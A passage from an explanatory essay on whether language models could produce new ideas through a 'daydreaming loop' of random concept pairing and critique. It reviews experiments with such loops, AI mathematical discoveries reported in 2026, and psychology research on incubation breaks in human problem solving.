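The critic has a harder job than the pun example suggests, because good ideas are rare. Suppose one pair in 10,000 leads to a good idea, and the critic accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. From 10,000 pairs it would accept about 0.9 good ideas and 100 bad ones, so fewer than 1% of the accepted ideas would be good. The program would then put those bad ideas back into the store as material for later rounds.

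### Loops that people have built

Boris Smus had already tried something similar with GPT-3. His script picked two random notes from his collection and prompted the model to connect them. The results were often nonsense and sometimes funny.

Goedecke's *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* describes building a version of Branwen's loop with the leading models of 2025. The models tended to make vague connections. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for example, a model might propose a touch screen that uses the networked nature of fungi, without explaining how that would work.

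The ideas improved when Goedecke supplied only mechanisms to combine and gave the system a specific problem he knew well. His expertise also helped him recognize the good ideas, which he had struggled to do in unfamiliar fields. The system eventually produced a few ideas he considered new and promising. But a loop aimed at a chosen problem is no longer random daydreaming, and in this case a person acted as the critic.

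In *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, the programmer zby tested whether models could invent the daydreaming loop. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released before Branwen's essay, wrote essays combining a given set of concepts, and another model scored the results. Some of the essays described the loop. But someone who already knew the answer had chosen the concepts, so the models didn't have to do the hardest part, finding the right few among thousands.

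*Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026), the most careful test, examined the parts of a loop of this kind. It had base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, continue a single sentence for 4,500 tokens with no task. Without intervention, they soon began repeating themselves. Discouraging repeated words and inserting the start of a new subject every few hundred tokens helped most. Compared with discouraging repetition alone, adding the new subjects raised surprise scores, as judged by another model, by 1.2 to 1.4 points out of 10.

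The more elaborate parts, including a critic inside the loop and memory carried across interruptions, added nothing. Ono Filho also had the models write rules for packing items into bins, a task a program can score exactly. Interruptions produced three to four times as many different working rules, but the best rule was no better.

When the program kept reusing the same few opening phrases, the models often copied long passages of their own earlier text verbatim. The judge, which received only the latest 600 tokens of that text, mistakenly gave many of the copies high scores for surprise. A daydreaming loop could fill its store with old ideas in the same way if its critic receives only recent text.

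None of these tests used a current leading model at close to the scale Branwen had in mind. Leaving an agent running doesn't test his idea either. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that a program called again as soon as they finished, with their memories and full history but no task. That setup can show what an agent does without a task, but not whether its later answers improve.

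### The discoveries of 2026

Branwen's starting point was that language models had not produced a single genuine breakthrough, despite all they know. That is no longer true. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

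Two later reports give some detail about how the systems worked. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a surprisingly fast method for a standard logic problem. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved the result with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

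All three systems settled questions that mathematicians had already written down. A model can work on such a question as an ordinary task, even for days, without ever thinking while no question is waiting. "No human input" means that nobody steered the work, but the system may or may not have explored unrelated ideas along the way. So the discoveries refute Branwen's premise, but they don't show whether a daydreaming loop would produce more of them.

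Mathematics also avoids much of the critic problem. Computers checked the main theorems in the DeepMind work, and a proof checker almost never accepts a false proof. A system can therefore try a huge number of bad ideas without storing many of them. Branwen's critic would have to judge whether a research question is worth asking, and no such checker exists for that.

### What happens when people take a break

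Branwen's comparison with people can also be tested, because psychologists have long studied incubation, which means taking a break from an unsolved problem. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes a classic experiment by Silveira with the cheap necklace problem. The solver must join four chains of three links each into a ring. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3, and the budget is 15 cents.

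The obvious method opens one link on each chain and costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart completely and use its three links to connect the others. After getting stuck, some participants filled in a short questionnaire and went back to work, while others took a four-hour break before going back. The break led more participants to solve the problem.

Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies of such breaks. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* gives the average effect as *d* = 0.29, a modest benefit, meaning that people who took a break scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on average than people who didn't. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who took a break would outscore a random person who didn't about 58% of the time.

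The breaks helped more when people did something undemanding than when they did a hard task or nothing. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* instead describes rest as usually better than another task, but notes that some studies found the opposite.

If a break helps someone solve a problem, that doesn't prove their brain was working on it during the break. The review *Creativity* points out that people may relax, forget a wrong approach, or return with a different view of the problem. For example, someone solving a puzzle about joining chains who keeps opening one link per chain may just need to stop thinking about that method.

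*The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* argues that people work on problems unconsciously during a break, because the most helpful break task held their attention but left some mental capacity free. But that task might instead have helped most because it let people forget a wrong approach without tiring them.

A better test distracts people as soon as they have seen the problem, before they can get stuck. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* cites an analysis of 92 such decision-making studies, which found a small average benefit (*g* = 0.224). In *On Making the Right Choice*, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) report a large experiment with 399 people under the conditions most likely to show an effect. Distraction led to no better choices than deliberate thought, and the earlier positive results turned out to come from small studies. This counts against the claim that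 unconscious thought beats conscious thought, though unconscious thought could still be better than none.

A break alone does nothing for a language model, but a program can restart the model without its failed attempts, which copies one likely benefit of breaks for people. In Ono Filho's loop, dropping all the earlier text at each interruption worked at least as well as keeping it. If people benefit from breaks mainly by forgetting, a model can get much of the same benefit from a fresh context, without background thought.

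Some evidence suggests that the brain's activity during rest helps with later planning. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Momennejad and colleagues in which signs of the brain replaying earlier experiences during rest predicted better planning afterwards. Replaying known material before a decision resembles Lin's preparation of a known context more than Branwen's search through random pairs. The study also found only a correlation, so the replay may not have caused the better planning.
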